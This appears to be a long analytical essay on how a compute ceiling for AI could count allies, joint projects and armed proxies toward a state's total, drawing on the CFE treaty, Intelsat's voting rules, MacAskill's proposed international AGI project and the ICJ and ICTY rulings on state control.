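The group limits below come from Article IV of the treaty, in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1993). The state limits come from Article VI, in the University of Oslo's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE)* (1990).

| Weapon | Limit for each group | Both groups together | Limit for any one state | State limit as a share of both groups |
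|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 40,000 | 13,300 | 33% |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 60,000 | 20,000 | 33% |
| Artillery pieces | 20,000 | 40,000 | 13,700 | 34% |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 13,600 | 5,150 | 38% |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 4,000 | 1,500 | 38% |

The state limit, usually called the sufficiency rule, was meant to stop any one state from having more than about a third of the weapons the treaty covered. A third of 40,000 tanks is 13,333, which the negotiators rounded to 13,300. If the Soviet Union held that many, its five allies could share the remaining 6,700 of the alliance's 20,000. Without the rule, the Soviet Union could have taken all 20,000. Every NATO member had far fewer than 13,300 tanks in Europe, so in practice the rule limited only the Soviet Union.

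The treaty counted weapons by owner, and only those between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. An American tank in Germany counted toward the totals for the United States and the western group, but a tank in Texas did not count.

Each group divided its total among its members and told the other group each member's maximum. If the eastern group had allotted all 20,000 tanks and Poland wanted to raise its maximum by 500, another eastern state would have had to lower its own by 500 first, or at the same time. A state did not create room for its allies merely by having fewer tanks than its maximum.

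The CFE treaty required members of a group to consult each other to keep their maximums within the group's limits. Chief Judge Markey had worried that an aggregation rule would push the Hunt family into similar coordination. The requirement did little harm in 1990, when the members of each group were already military allies.

### Members of the eastern group join NATO

The Warsaw Pact dissolved in July 1991 and the Soviet Union broke up that December, before the CFE treaty entered into force. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Fact Sheet* (2022) states that the pact's obligations passed to the Soviet Union and the successor states. Eight former Soviet republics divided the Soviet share among themselves under an agreement signed in Tashkent in May 1992, according to Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty (2023).

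The next month, all the parties met in Oslo and redefined the two groups as plain lists of states. Their document, which the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office published with the treaty, noted that the Warsaw Pact's founding treaty was no longer in force and that some members of the eastern group had never signed it. The eastern group was no longer an alliance, and two of its members, Armenia and Azerbaijan, were at war with each other.

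NATO admitted the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland in 1999, and Bulgaria, Romania and Slovakia in 2004. All the Soviet Union's former allies in the eastern group were now in NATO, but the treaty still counted their tanks toward the east. Since the Soviet Union could have had no more than 13,300 of the group's 20,000 tanks, at least 6,700 were left for these countries. NATO's members could therefore have 20,000 + 6,700 = 26,700 tanks between them, while Russia and the other former Soviet republics in the group could have 13,300. The treaty had been designed to give the two sides equal limits, and one side's limit was now twice the other's. (Most countries had fewer tanks than the treaty allowed, so the real forces differed from these figures.)

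Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left an even larger gap. They had been part of the Soviet Union in 1990 and stayed out of the treaty after independence. When they joined NATO in 2004, their territory was outside the treaty's area, so tanks other allies stationed there would not have counted toward either group.

The negotiators could instead have defined each group by current alliance membership. NATO would then have had to fit its new members' tanks within its existing limit of 20,000, so the treaty would have limited the alliance's growth as well as its weapons. Russia would presumably have welcomed this rule, but it is hard to imagine NATO accepting it.

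### National and territorial ceilings

In November 1999 the parties, by then 30 states, signed an agreement in Istanbul to replace the group limits with two limits on each state. A *national ceiling* limited the weapons a state owned anywhere in the treaty's area. A *territorial ceiling* limited the tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery on a state's soil, whoever owned them. If Germany stationed 100 tanks in Poland, they would count toward Germany's national ceiling and Poland's territorial ceiling.

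The same tanks count toward two limits with different purposes. The national ceiling restricts how strong one state can become, and the territorial ceiling restricts how many weapons several states can gather near a neighbour's border. Under these ceilings, the computing power of Kokotajlo's American data centres in Mongolia would count toward the United States' national limit and Mongolia's territorial one. China's off switch would not count toward either, since China would neither own nor host the machines.

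Neither ceiling adds allies together, so nobody has to revise the rule when a state changes sides, but an alliance can grow without limit by admitting members. Russia could accept this partly because territorial ceilings would still restrict how many tanks NATO could place in Poland. The adapted treaty, printed in full by the Dutch government's official publications service (Officiële bekendmakingen, 2001), was also open to other European states, so the Baltic states could have joined.

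The adapted treaty needed ratification by all 30 parties and never entered into force. Russia, Belarus and Kazakhstan ratified it. NATO's members refused to ratify it until Russia had withdrawn its forces from Georgia and Moldova, as it had promised in Istanbul. Russia replied that ratification and the withdrawals were separate matters.

Russia suspended the original treaty in December 2007. NATO members stopped sharing treaty data with Russia in 2011, and in 2015 Russia left the group that met to discuss the treaty. Russia formally withdrew on November 7, 2023, and the United States and its NATO allies responded by suspending the treaty.

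Outdated groups of states were one of Russia's main complaints, but probably not the main reason the treaty failed. The parties had agreed on a better counting rule by 1999, but their dispute over Russian troops kept it from taking effect. The case still suggests that a ceiling should include a procedure for moving states between groups, because the parties may be unable to agree on one after a state has changed alliances.

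### British and French submarines

Soviet and American negotiators had disagreed about counting allies long before the CFE treaty. In May 1972 they reached a five-year agreement to limit long-range nuclear missiles. The United States could have up to 44 modern missile submarines with 710 launchers, and the Soviet Union up to 62 with 950. The agreement did not mention the submarines of Britain and France.

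On May 17, nine days before the signing, Soviet negotiator Vladimir Semenov said the Soviet Union agreed that the United States and its NATO allies could together have up to 50 ballistic missile submarines with 800 launchers (Federation of American Scientists, *Interim Agreement*, 1972). The United States had 41 submarines with 656 launchers, which left nine submarines and 144 launchers for the allies. The Soviet Union claimed the right to a matching increase if the allies acquired more submarines than they had in service or under construction.

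The agreement let the United States go from 41 submarines to 44 by retiring older missiles. With nine allied submarines, the total would have been 53, three above Semenov's limit of 50. Under the Soviet count, the allied submarines would have used up part of the United States' own allowance.

The American negotiator, Gerard Smith, replied on May 24 that the United States did not accept the Soviet reasoning. Both men repeated their positions on May 26, and the two governments signed the agreement that day without settling the point. The allies had no more than nine submarines while the agreement lasted, so the Soviet Union never had reason to act on its claim.

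Both sides had a case. A British submarine's missile would do as much damage to Moscow as an American one's, but the United States could not promise to limit forces it did not command. The Soviet argument was stronger for British forces than for French ones, because Britain bought its missiles from the United States and had assigned its submarines to NATO, while France built its own missiles and had left NATO's military command. A rule based on dependence on a supplier might have counted the British submarines and left out the French ones.

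The negotiators could also deal with the disagreement by setting unequal limits. The Soviet Union's limit of 62 submarines was 18 higher than the American limit, and Semenov described the agreement as partial compensation for the imbalance. Allied submarines were only part of that imbalance. The US State Department's *Paper Prepared by the National Security Council Staff* records a Soviet argument that the United States could base its submarines closer to its opponent. Unequal limits let each side keep its own view of whether allies counted, but they depend on the allies' forces staying about the same size.

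During the 1980s talks on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union again demanded that British and French missiles count. It dropped the demand before signing a treaty with the United States in 1987.

### How often allies keep their promises

A rule could also multiply an ally's share by the chance that the ally would help, and count only the result. Political scientists have tried to estimate this chance from past wars, with very different results.

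Two early studies, by Alan Sabrosky and by Randolph Siverson and Joel King, found that allies seldom joined each other's wars. In *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000) checked what each treaty had promised and found that allies kept their commitments much more often than those studies suggested. Many treaties apply only to certain enemies or regions, and some do not require anyone to fight. For example, the United States promised to defend the members of a Southeast Asian alliance against communist attack only, so it broke no promise under that treaty when it stayed out of India's war with Pakistan in 1971.

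*Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War* (Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, 2018) applied a similar method to a longer period. The newest estimate is from *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, 2025). The table also uses *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm, 2023), a review for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment.

| Study | Period | What the study asked | Share of promises kept |
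|---|---|---|---|
| Sabrosky | 1816–1965 | Did the ally join the war? | 27% |
| Siverson and King | 1815–1965 | Did the ally join the war? | 23% |
| Leeds and colleagues | 1816–1945 | Did the ally do what its treaty promised? | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | Did the ally do what its treaty promised? | 50% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, defence alliances only | 1816–2003 | Did the ally fight for its partner? | 41% |
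| Chiba, Johnson and Leeds | About 200 years | Did the members keep the alliance's promises? | About two-thirds |

The success rate differs greatly by period. Storm counts 59 tests of an alliance before 1945 and 43 from 1945 onward, and cites a success rate of 13.95% for defence alliances, which matches six successes in 43. The 41% for the whole period corresponds to 42 successes in 102, which leaves 36 in 59, or 61%, before 1945. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds also find that alliances were less reliable after the Second World War, especially those with more than two states, but they warn that a few closely related cases account for that result.

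Storm gives good reasons to doubt that modern allies are as unreliable as these figures suggest. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann count a state as taking part in a war only if it sends at least 1,000 troops or loses at least 100 people in battle. Weapons, bases and naval patrols do not count. By this standard, the United States has not kept any alliance promise since 1945, even though its navy escorted supply ships for Taiwan during the 1958 crisis.

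The studies also leave out alliances that never had to fight. An enemy is less likely to attack a state whose allies will clearly defend it, so the alliances that are tested may be unusually weak. Of the defence alliances active between 1945 and 2003, 19% were tested, compared with 53% in the earlier period. NATO has invoked its mutual defence promise once, after the attacks of September 11, 2001, but the studies don't count this because they cover only wars between states.

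Even a perfect estimate of whether an ally would fight is not quite what a ceiling requires. Lending computers for a month is a much smaller commitment than sending soldiers to war, so an ally that refused to fight might still lend its machines. A weighted rule would also give states a reason to seem unreliable, since P and Q could lower P's total by quarrelling in public.

### Measuring one state's authority over another

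In *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009), the political scientist David Lake suggests another way to count by degrees. He argues that some states have a degree of authority over others, even though all are legally sovereign. He measures that authority from facts outsiders can check.

| Area | Lake's indicators of a dominant state's authority |
|---|---|
| Security | The dominant state's troops on the other state's soil, relative to population; how few alliances the other state has independently |
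| Economy | How closely the other state ties its currency to the dominant state's; how much it depends on trade with the dominant state compared with other great powers |

Lake scales each indicator against the highest value in a base year and averages the two indicators in each area. If Q scored 0.8 for P's troops and 0.4 for its lack of independent alliances, its security score would be 0.6. A ceiling that used this score as a weight would attribute 3.6 of Q's 6 points of computing power to P (0.6 × 6).

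These measures fit the purpose of a ceiling better than wartime reliability does, because they concern whether one state can direct another. They would have distinguished Britain from France in 1972, since American troops were based in Britain but had left France. Lake found that states under more American authority were more likely to join American-led coalitions.

However, authority in one area may not carry over to another. Germany hosted tens of thousands of American troops in 2003 and still opposed the invasion of Iraq. In addition, a score of 0.6 compares Q with other states and does not mean that P can use 60% of Q's machines. Officials would also need to know, for example, whether P can switch off Q's data centres or choose what they run.

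### Blocs of states in a proposal for AI chips

Some proposals for controlling AI also group states into blocs. *Part III* of Aarne and Petrie's (2025) series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees discusses adding a security processor to AI chips so that governments could check or restrict how others use them. One of its options for preserving the balance of power is a mutual veto, under which each bloc could disable much of the others' AI computing power by withholding licences that the chips would need to keep running.

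Aarne and Petrie also consider a chip with two security processors, one from each of two rival blocs. The chip would lock if the processors' outputs did not match. They think this would work best if there were only two blocs, and the members of each trusted one another but not the other bloc. Elsewhere they treat single states as the unit, for example when they discuss preventing one state from getting too far ahead.

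A state that changed blocs would cause more trouble under these designs than under the CFE treaty, where Hungary's move to NATO left some figures out of date. With a mutual veto, the state's new partners might still be able to disable its chips, while its former partners, now on the other side, would not. The blocs would have to reissue the licences, but the bloc gaining a member would have little reason to give its rival a veto over that member's chips.

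### State P's score

The next table starts from the 25% that P reaches under a 50% ownership threshold and changes only how Q is counted. The weighted rows use three of the estimates of how often allies keep their promises.

| Treatment of Q | Sum | P's aggregate share |
|---|---|---|
| National ceiling | 18 + 4 + 3 | 25% |
| Group ceiling | 18 + 4 + 3 + 6 | 31% |
| Weighted, 14% chance of support | 25 + 0.84 | 25.84% |
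| Weighted, 50% chance of support | 25 + 3 | 28% |
| Weighted, 74.5% chance of support | 25 + 4.47 | 29.47% |

If *p* is the chance that Q would support P, the weighted total is 25 + 6*p* percent. P is already at the ceiling, so any chance above zero puts it over, and the estimate of *p* determines how much P must give up. If *p* is 0.5, the total is 28%, but in a crisis P will have 31% if Q lends all its machines and 25% if Q refuses. If the ceiling is meant to guard against the worst case, its designers should probably count Q in full or set a separate limit for the group.

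The CFE treaty's group limit for tanks was about 1.5 times its limit for a single state. With the same ratio, P's individual limit of 25% would correspond to a group limit of 37.5%. P and Q together have 31%, so Q could add 6.5 points while P could add nothing. The alliance could exist but not grow indefinitely, and P would not be held responsible for machines it may be unable to use.

The group limit would still depend on who belonged to the group. If Q left P's alliance for a rival one with 35%, the rival group would rise to 41% even if no one built a new data centre. The CFE treaty gave its members 40 months to complete their arms reductions, and a ceiling could allow a similar period after a state changes sides.

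## Coalitions in weighted votes: Intelsat and a proposed AGI project

A treaty body can count two allies separately as long as each owns and runs its own computers. If they pool their machines in a joint project and vote on how to use them, the treaty body has to decide how much of the project belongs to each. Dividing the project by votes, so that a state with 30% of the votes answers for 30% of the machines, would reflect each state's influence poorly. If proposals pass by a simple majority, a member with 51% of the votes decides everything, even when a member with 49% objects.

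### The Banzhaf index

The *Banzhaf index* measures how often a member's vote turns a losing coalition into a winning one. The American lawyer John Banzhaf published it in 1965, though Lionel Penrose had described the same idea in 1946. The calculation covers every group of members with enough votes to pass a proposal. Each time a member's departure would leave such a group short, that member has what *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* calls a "swing". A member's index is its number of swings divided by the total for all members.

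Suppose A has 45 votes, B has 35 and C has 20.

| Group | Votes | Swings if a proposal needs more than half | Swings if it needs two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 80 | A, B | A, B |
| A and C | 65 | A, C | The group loses |
| B and C | 55 | B, C | The group loses |
| A, B and C | 100 | None | A, B |

Under a simple majority, each member has two of the six swings, so all three have an index of one third. A's 45 votes are worth no more than C's 20, because any two members can outvote the third. Under a two-thirds rule, A and B have an index of one half each, and C has zero.

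Suppose B and C agree to always vote together. Under a simple majority, their 55 votes decide every vote. Their combined index rises from two thirds to one, and A's falls from one third to zero, although each member has as many votes as before. If B decides how the pair votes, B controls the body with 35% of the votes. Under the two-thirds rule the pact has less effect, because B and C still need A.

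Members of real institutions have had votes but no power. *Voting power* gives the example of the early European Economic Community, where a decision needed 12 votes, Luxembourg had one vote and every other member had an even number. The other members' votes for a decision always added up to an even number, either at least 12 or at most 10, so Luxembourg's vote could never change the result.

Walther's *An Analysis of Weighted Voting Systems Using the Banzhaf Value* reports that New York courts have accepted the Banzhaf index for judging weighted voting systems. However, the index treats every combination of yes and no votes as equally likely, as if each member tossed a coin. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* criticises this approach. The assumption is especially doubtful for allies, who often vote the same way. The index can show what a set of voting rules allows, but it can't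 predict how states will vote.

### The American share of Intelsat

Intelsat was an international organisation that owned and ran communications satellites. It began in August 1964 under a temporary agreement, which the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) prints in full. An annex gave each of 19 prospective members a quota, which set its share of costs, ownership and votes. The United States had 61%, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. The American member was a company, the Communications Satellite Corporation, which also managed the system for all the members.

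Most decisions needed only a majority of the votes cast, so the United States could make them alone. For 14 kinds of decision, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's votes by at least 12.5 points. The United States had 61, so these proposals needed 73.5. The other members had 39 between them, so the United States could block anything, but it could not pass these proposals without help. To pass one with just two partners, it needed Britain and either France or West Germany.

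The 15 European members had 30.5 votes. If they all opposed a proposal, the United States could turn only to Canada, Australia and Japan, which had 3.75 + 2.75 + 2 = 8.5 votes, four fewer than the 12.5 it needed. But for certain decisions about the first satellites, the required margin fell to 8.5 after 60 days. A united Europe could therefore delay these decisions for only two months if the other three members sided with the United States. The numbers match so exactly that the negotiators probably had a European bloc in mind when they chose them.

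New members could join, and everyone's quota would shrink in proportion to make room for them. But the agreement limited the newcomers' combined original quotas to 17%, so however many states joined, their arrival could not reduce the American quota below 61% × 0.83 = 50.6%, which was still a majority.

### The 40% limit

In 1971 governments agreed on permanent rules, which took effect in February 1973. A member's investment share now depended on how much it used the satellites, and its votes on the board of governors depended mostly on that use too. Article IX of the agreement (United Nations edition, 1981) barred any governor from casting more than 40% of the votes. The board shared any excess equally among the other governors. For example, if the United States was entitled to 50% and there were 20 other governors, it would cast 40% and each of the others would gain half a percentage point.

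The board had to try for unanimity first. If that failed, a substantive proposal needed approval from either at least four governors with two thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, however many votes they held.

A member with 40% of the votes could block the first route alone, since the others had only 60%, but not the second. On a board of 21, any 18 governors could pass a proposal by the second route, so the United States would need three others to block one. To pass a proposal by the first route, it would also need at least three others, who together held another 26.7% of the votes.

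Other Intelsat bodies did not weight votes by size. In the Assembly of Parties, which considered general policy, each state had one vote and substantive decisions needed two thirds of those voting (Article VII of the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971)). A member could therefore have 40% of the votes on the board but only one vote among dozens in the Assembly.

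The 40% limit was a real ceiling on one actor's share, but it had almost no rule for attributing one member's votes to another. Members too small for their own seats could form a group and share a governor, whose votes were subject to the limit. But if Britain had 10% and always voted with the United States, Article IX did not add their votes together. Britain would even receive part of any American share above 40%. The requirement for four governors reduced the danger somewhat, because two governors could not pass a proposal alone, however many votes they had.

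### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

The philosopher William MacAskill wants to use Intelsat as a model for developing AGI. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is a better model than the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, or the physics laboratory CERN, because people will probably use AGI mainly for commercial purposes. MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) gives a detailed plan based on this idea. It defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can.

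The project's nine founders would be the five members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries important to producing AI chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). All members would stop training the most advanced models outside the project. Each member's shares in the project would determine its votes.

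| Holder | Equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| Reserved for all countries in good standing | 10% |
| For sale to other members, including companies | 23% |

A country is in good standing if it has not attacked members or trained very large models without permission. Only countries may vote, though companies may buy equity.

Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, which the United States holds by itself. It can therefore make these decisions alone, and nobody else can make them without it, so its Banzhaf index for them is one. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI and when to deploy it, need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. MacAskill says this puts meaningful limits on American power where it matters most.

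### Two thirds of what?

The plan doesn't specify whether non-voting equity counts toward the total when officials calculate two thirds. MacAskill gives the United States 52% of the votes, which is correct only if all the equity carries votes. If companies buy the entire 23% and officials exclude it from the total, the United States has 52/77 = 67.5%, more than two thirds. The same would be true at the start, before anyone buys any of the 23%.

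The 10% equity for countries in good standing may not carry votes either. Only countries with more than 1% of the investment would sit on the board, and MacAskill lists influence over decisions as a benefit that only members receive. If officials leave out this equity too, the total is 67 and the United States has 77.6% of it.

The United States has two thirds of the vote by itself whenever the voting equity totals 78 points or less, because its 52 points are two thirds of 78. To prevent this, other countries would have to buy more than 1 point of the equity for sale if the reserved 10% counts in the vote, or more than 11 points if it doesn't.

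The founders' agreement would then be the only check on major decisions, but the draft treaty in MacAskill's appendix omits it and requires only two thirds of the votes. This omission, which may well be an oversight, makes a large difference to who can pass or block a decision, as the next table shows for two of the possible totals.

| Decision | Who can pass it | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
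| Ordinary | The United States alone | The United States alone |
| Major, draft treaty, all 100 points vote | The United States with others holding 14.7 points | The United States, or others with more than 33.3 points |
| Major, draft treaty, 77 points vote | The United States alone | The United States alone |
| Major, main proposal, all 100 points vote | The United States with five other founders, if its supporters hold 14.7 points | The United States, any four founders, or others with more than 33.3 points |
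| Major, main proposal, 77 points vote | The United States with five other founders | The United States, or any four founders |

With all 100 points voting, the nine founders have 67, just enough for two thirds, so everyone else's 33 can't block them. If 77 points were voting under the draft treaty, the United States could amend the treaty, declare other countries in or out of good standing, and change the rules meant to keep the AI from being loyal to one country.

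Officials could instead read the draft as keeping non-voting equity in the total, so that a major decision would always need 66.7 points. If only the founders' 67 points could vote, any founder with more than a third of a point could block a major decision. The draft could therefore let the United States decide alone or give most of its partners a veto, depending on whether non-voting equity counts toward the total.

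The plan's footnotes, which appear in a copy called *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, don't settle the question. MacAskill warns that many of his details are probably wrong, and a lawyer could fix this one in a sentence. A treaty that used votes to attribute power would have to settle it before anyone could calculate a share.

### The Five Eyes as a bloc

If 77 points vote, the founders' condition lowers the United States' Banzhaf index from 100% to 25%. A major decision then passes if the United States and at least five of the eight other founders agree. There are 93 combinations of five or more of those eight founders, and the United States has a swing in all of them. Another founder has a swing only when it is one of exactly five in favour, which happens in 35 combinations. The swings add up to 93 + 8 × 35 = 373, so the United States has 93/373, or 25%, and each of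 the other founders has 35/373, or 9.4%.

The 25% figure makes the United States look weaker than it is, since nothing passes without it. The figure also assumes that US partners vote independently. If the Five Eyes countries always vote together, they need only one of the four chip countries to join them. At least one of the four joins in 15 possible combinations. The bloc has a swing in all 15, while each chip country has a swing only when it joins alone. The bloc therefore has 15 of the 19 swings, an index of 79%. The same five countries have a combined index of 62% when they vote separately.

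The four chip countries could still block a major decision, but only if all four opposed it, so Washington would need to persuade just one of them to prevent this.

MacAskill also proposes checks that don't depend on votes. Half of the project's data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that shut the data centres down. The project would encrypt the AI models and divide them among the founders, so that using them would require six of the nine to consent. These measures would make it much harder for the United States to take over the project, though being able to shut down a data centre wouldn't let a partner choose what runs there.

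MacAskill admits that the United States might refuse to accept the switches. His alternative is for each founder to own some of the chips and be able to destroy them. An ownership test would then attribute each chip to the founder that owned it, even though the project decided how to use it.

### Whether the project is one actor

MacAskill's case for a multinational project is a reason not to count its members together. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if one member government becomes more authoritarian, the others can oppose it. A ceiling that attributed the whole project to every member would not account for that opposition. A member such as New Zealand would be responsible for machines it could not direct, so governments might prefer to build AGI alone.

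This argument is convincing for decisions that need several governments' consent. But the United States could make most of the project's decisions over everyone else's objections, so those decisions seem to belong to one actor.

A country outside the project would face a single organisation with a near monopoly on the most advanced AI. If the country lost its good standing, members would cut it out of all AI-related trade, and whether they voted 52 to 48 or unanimously would make little difference to it. *AGI and World Government* supports this concern in considering whether the first AGI project could become a world government in practice. Other countries could try to prevent this by threatening war or withholding parts for chips, but Forethought notes that they are less likely to succeed against a coalition, which would have more military power and could include the whole chip supply chain.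 The countries best placed to resist the project from outside would therefore already be members, checking each other within it.

Which view is right depends on what the ceiling is for. If it is meant to stop one government from ruling the others, internal checks should reduce how much of the project's power counts toward each member's total. But if the aim is to leave outsiders an alternative to the project, the project should count as one actor however its members vote. A ceiling could serve both purposes with two limits like the CFE treaty's, one for the whole project and one for each member's share of it. MacAskill's project would exceed both limits if they were set at 25%, since even pro rata counting gives the United States 52% of a near monopoly. He wants at least a temporary monopoly so that the project could slow down at dangerous moments, and a ceiling would remove that benefit.

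MacAskill himself worries that an international project would concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would, and that it would make worse decisions. He says in a footnote that he has become more hesitant about the idea since he first wrote the note, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI systems safe. He also concedes that the voting rules underrepresent most of the world's people. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes most of the work as closer to a draft than its usual publications.

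His draft treaty, like Intelsat's first agreement, is temporary. The members would make permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. Intelsat is an encouraging precedent because the United States accepted a 40% limit after starting with 61%. But the United States could not use its satellites to force other countries to accept its terms. A government that controlled far more capable AI than anyone else might see little reason to renegotiate.

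### State P's score

Suppose State P puts 11 of its 18 points of computing power into a joint project. State Q adds 3 of its 6, and State V, which has no tie to P, adds 6. The project has 20% of the world total. Votes follow contributions, so P has 55%, Q has 15% and V has 30%. Ordinary decisions need a majority and major ones need two thirds. Outside the project, P still has 7 points of its own, plus 4 through Company S and 3 through Company T, for a total of 14.

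| How the project counts toward P | Sum | P's aggregate share |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to P's votes | 14 + 11 | 25% |
| In proportion to P's Banzhaf index for major decisions | 14 + 12 | 26% |
| In full if P can pass ordinary decisions alone | 14 + 20 | 34% |
| In full only if P can pass major decisions alone | 14 + 0 | 14% |
| The same, if P and Q vote as a bloc | 14 + 20 | 34% |

P needs either Q or V to pass a major decision, which gives it three of the five swings and a Banzhaf index of 60%. The Shapley–Shubik index, the best-known alternative, treats the members as joining a coalition one at a time and counts how often each one provides the deciding votes. It gives P two thirds, which would bring the total to 27.3%, so a treaty that used an index would have to specify which one.

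The 14% result leaves P a way to evade the ceiling. P could move 11 points into a project where it needs one partner's consent for major decisions, and then build 11 more points of its own. Counting at least P's contribution toward its total would prevent this, and the whole project would count if P can decide how to use the machines.

Q's promise to vote with P adds 20 points to P's total in the last row, the largest change in the table. As with parallel trades or prices, matching votes alone would be weak evidence of such a promise. Officials would learn more from votes in which Q supported P against Q's own interests.

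## Armed groups acting for a state: the Nicaragua, Tadić and Bosnia cases

A state that arms rebels abroad often denies any link to them. Officials can read the membership and voting rules of a joint project, but with an armed group there may be no document showing who commands whom. International courts have had to decide when such a group acts for the state behind it, because a state could otherwise pay others to do what the law forbids it to do itself. In three judgments between 1986 and 2007, two courts disagreed about how much control the state must have over the group.

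### The contras

Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court for disputes between states, for supporting the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. The ICJ (1986) found that the United States had funded the contras' military activities from 1981 until the end of September 1984, and had largely financed, trained, armed and organised the FDN, one of the two main rebel groups. According to press reports, the contras grew from 500 men in December 1981 to 12,000 in November 1983.

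Edgar Chamorro, a former FDN leader, gave evidence that the CIA had chosen or approved the group's leaders. He said the CIA told the rebels not to destroy farms and crops in 1983, then told them the opposite in 1984. Nicaragua also argued that new American money had come before every contra offensive. The Court replied that rebels can't attack without funds, so the timing did not prove that the United States had planned the attacks. It accepted that Americans had helped plan a number of operations, but not that they had devised all of the contras' strategy. The United States refused to take part in this stage of the case, so its lawyers never cross-examined the witnesses.

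Nicaragua accused the contras of killing, torturing and kidnapping civilians. The ICJ required proof that the United States had *effective control* of the particular operations in which the contras committed these acts before it would attribute them to the United States. Paying for the force, training it and choosing its targets were not enough. The ICJ held that even general control over a highly dependent force would not be enough without further evidence.

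The CIA also paid Latin American agents who blew up oil pipelines and attacked ports. The Court attributed those attacks to the United States, because American agents had taken part in planning, directing and supporting them.

The Court considered separately whether the contras were so dependent on the United States, and so much under its control, that the law should treat them as part of the American government. Lawyers now call this test *complete dependence*. If a group meets it, everything the group does in that role counts as the state's conduct. The Court thought the contras had been completely dependent in the early years, but it lacked the evidence to say how far the United States had used the control that came with this dependence. The contras also kept fighting after American military aid stopped.

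The United States still lost most of the case. According to the ICJ's summary of the judgment, *Case Concerning the Military and Paramilitary Activities in and Against Nicaragua*, the Court decided by twelve votes to three that arming and funding the contras was itself unlawful intervention. The journal article *Determining U.S. Responsibility for Contra Operations Under International Law* criticises the Court for going no further, despite its findings about who financed, armed and organised the rebels.

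### The Bosnian Serb army

The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) tried individuals, not states. One was Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of crimes against Muslims in 1992. Some of the charges applied only in an international war, so the judges had to decide whether the Bosnian Serb army was fighting on behalf of Yugoslavia, which by then consisted of Serbia and Montenegro. The trial judges applied the effective control test and acquitted him on those charges.

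In May 1992 the UN Security Council demanded that the Yugoslav army stop interfering in Bosnia. The army formally withdrew on May 19, but its Bosnian Serb soldiers stayed behind with their equipment and became the Bosnian Serb army. Most commanders kept their units, and the Yugoslav government in Belgrade continued to pay the officers.

In its appeal judgment, the ICTY (1999) rejected effective control as the test for organised armed groups and replaced it with *overall control*. A state has overall control if it finances or equips the group and also helps coordinate or plan its general military activity. The state is then responsible for everything the group does, even acts that go against the state's instructions. The judges reasoned that members of an organised group obey their commander, so a state that controls the group as a whole doesn't need to order each act. They kept a stricter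 rule for individuals and unorganised crowds, which requires specific instructions or the state's public approval afterwards.

The judges cited earlier cases in which courts had not required proof of specific orders. The European Court of Human Rights, for example, had held Turkey responsible for the actions of the authorities in northern Cyprus because of the large number of Turkish troops there. But giving a group money and weapons is not enough to establish overall control. Some states gave the Palestine Liberation Organization bases and military aid, and other states did not hold them responsible for its actions.

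The trial and appeals judges agreed that the two armies had similar war aims but drew opposite conclusions. The trial judges thought Belgrade had little need to control an army that wanted the same things. The appeals judges thought the shared aims left Belgrade little need to overrule that army's commanders, so the lack of such orders did not show that the army was independent. Both inferences are reasonable, so we can't tell from shared aims whether an army is a subordinate or a willing ally. The salaries, the officers' careers and Belgrade's part in directing operations were better evidence of which it was.

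The appeals judges also warned that states can evade responsibility through "superficial restructuring" of their forces if courts rely on official structures. A principal could similarly evade a ceiling by renaming a data centre's operator while keeping its staff, machines and suppliers in place.

### Srebrenica and the return to effective control

In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslims at Srebrenica. Bosnia had already sued Yugoslavia for genocide, and Serbia was the defendant by the time of the judgment. The ICJ's *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime* (2007) summarises how the Court decided whether the massacre was Serbia's own act.

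The Court first applied the test of complete dependence, under which the group must be merely the state's instrument. The Bosnian Serbs did not meet it, because their leaders had disagreed with Belgrade over strategy and had some real independence.

It then turned to Article 8 of the articles on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. Courts often treat the articles as a statement of existing law, although they are not a treaty. As reproduced in *International Law Commission Report*, a page from the International Committee of the Red Cross, Article 8 attributes people's conduct to a state if they were "acting on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of, that State". Any one of the three is enough. The Court interpreted "control" as effective control of the specific operation, and found no proof that Belgrade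 had ordered the killings or controlled the operation.

The Court gave three main reasons for rejecting overall control as a test of responsibility. The ICTY tries individuals, so its views on the responsibility of states carry less weight. Whether a war is international and whether a state is responsible for a particular act are different questions, which may need different tests. Finally, a state is responsible only for its own conduct, and the overall control test would hold it responsible for acts too loosely connected to it.

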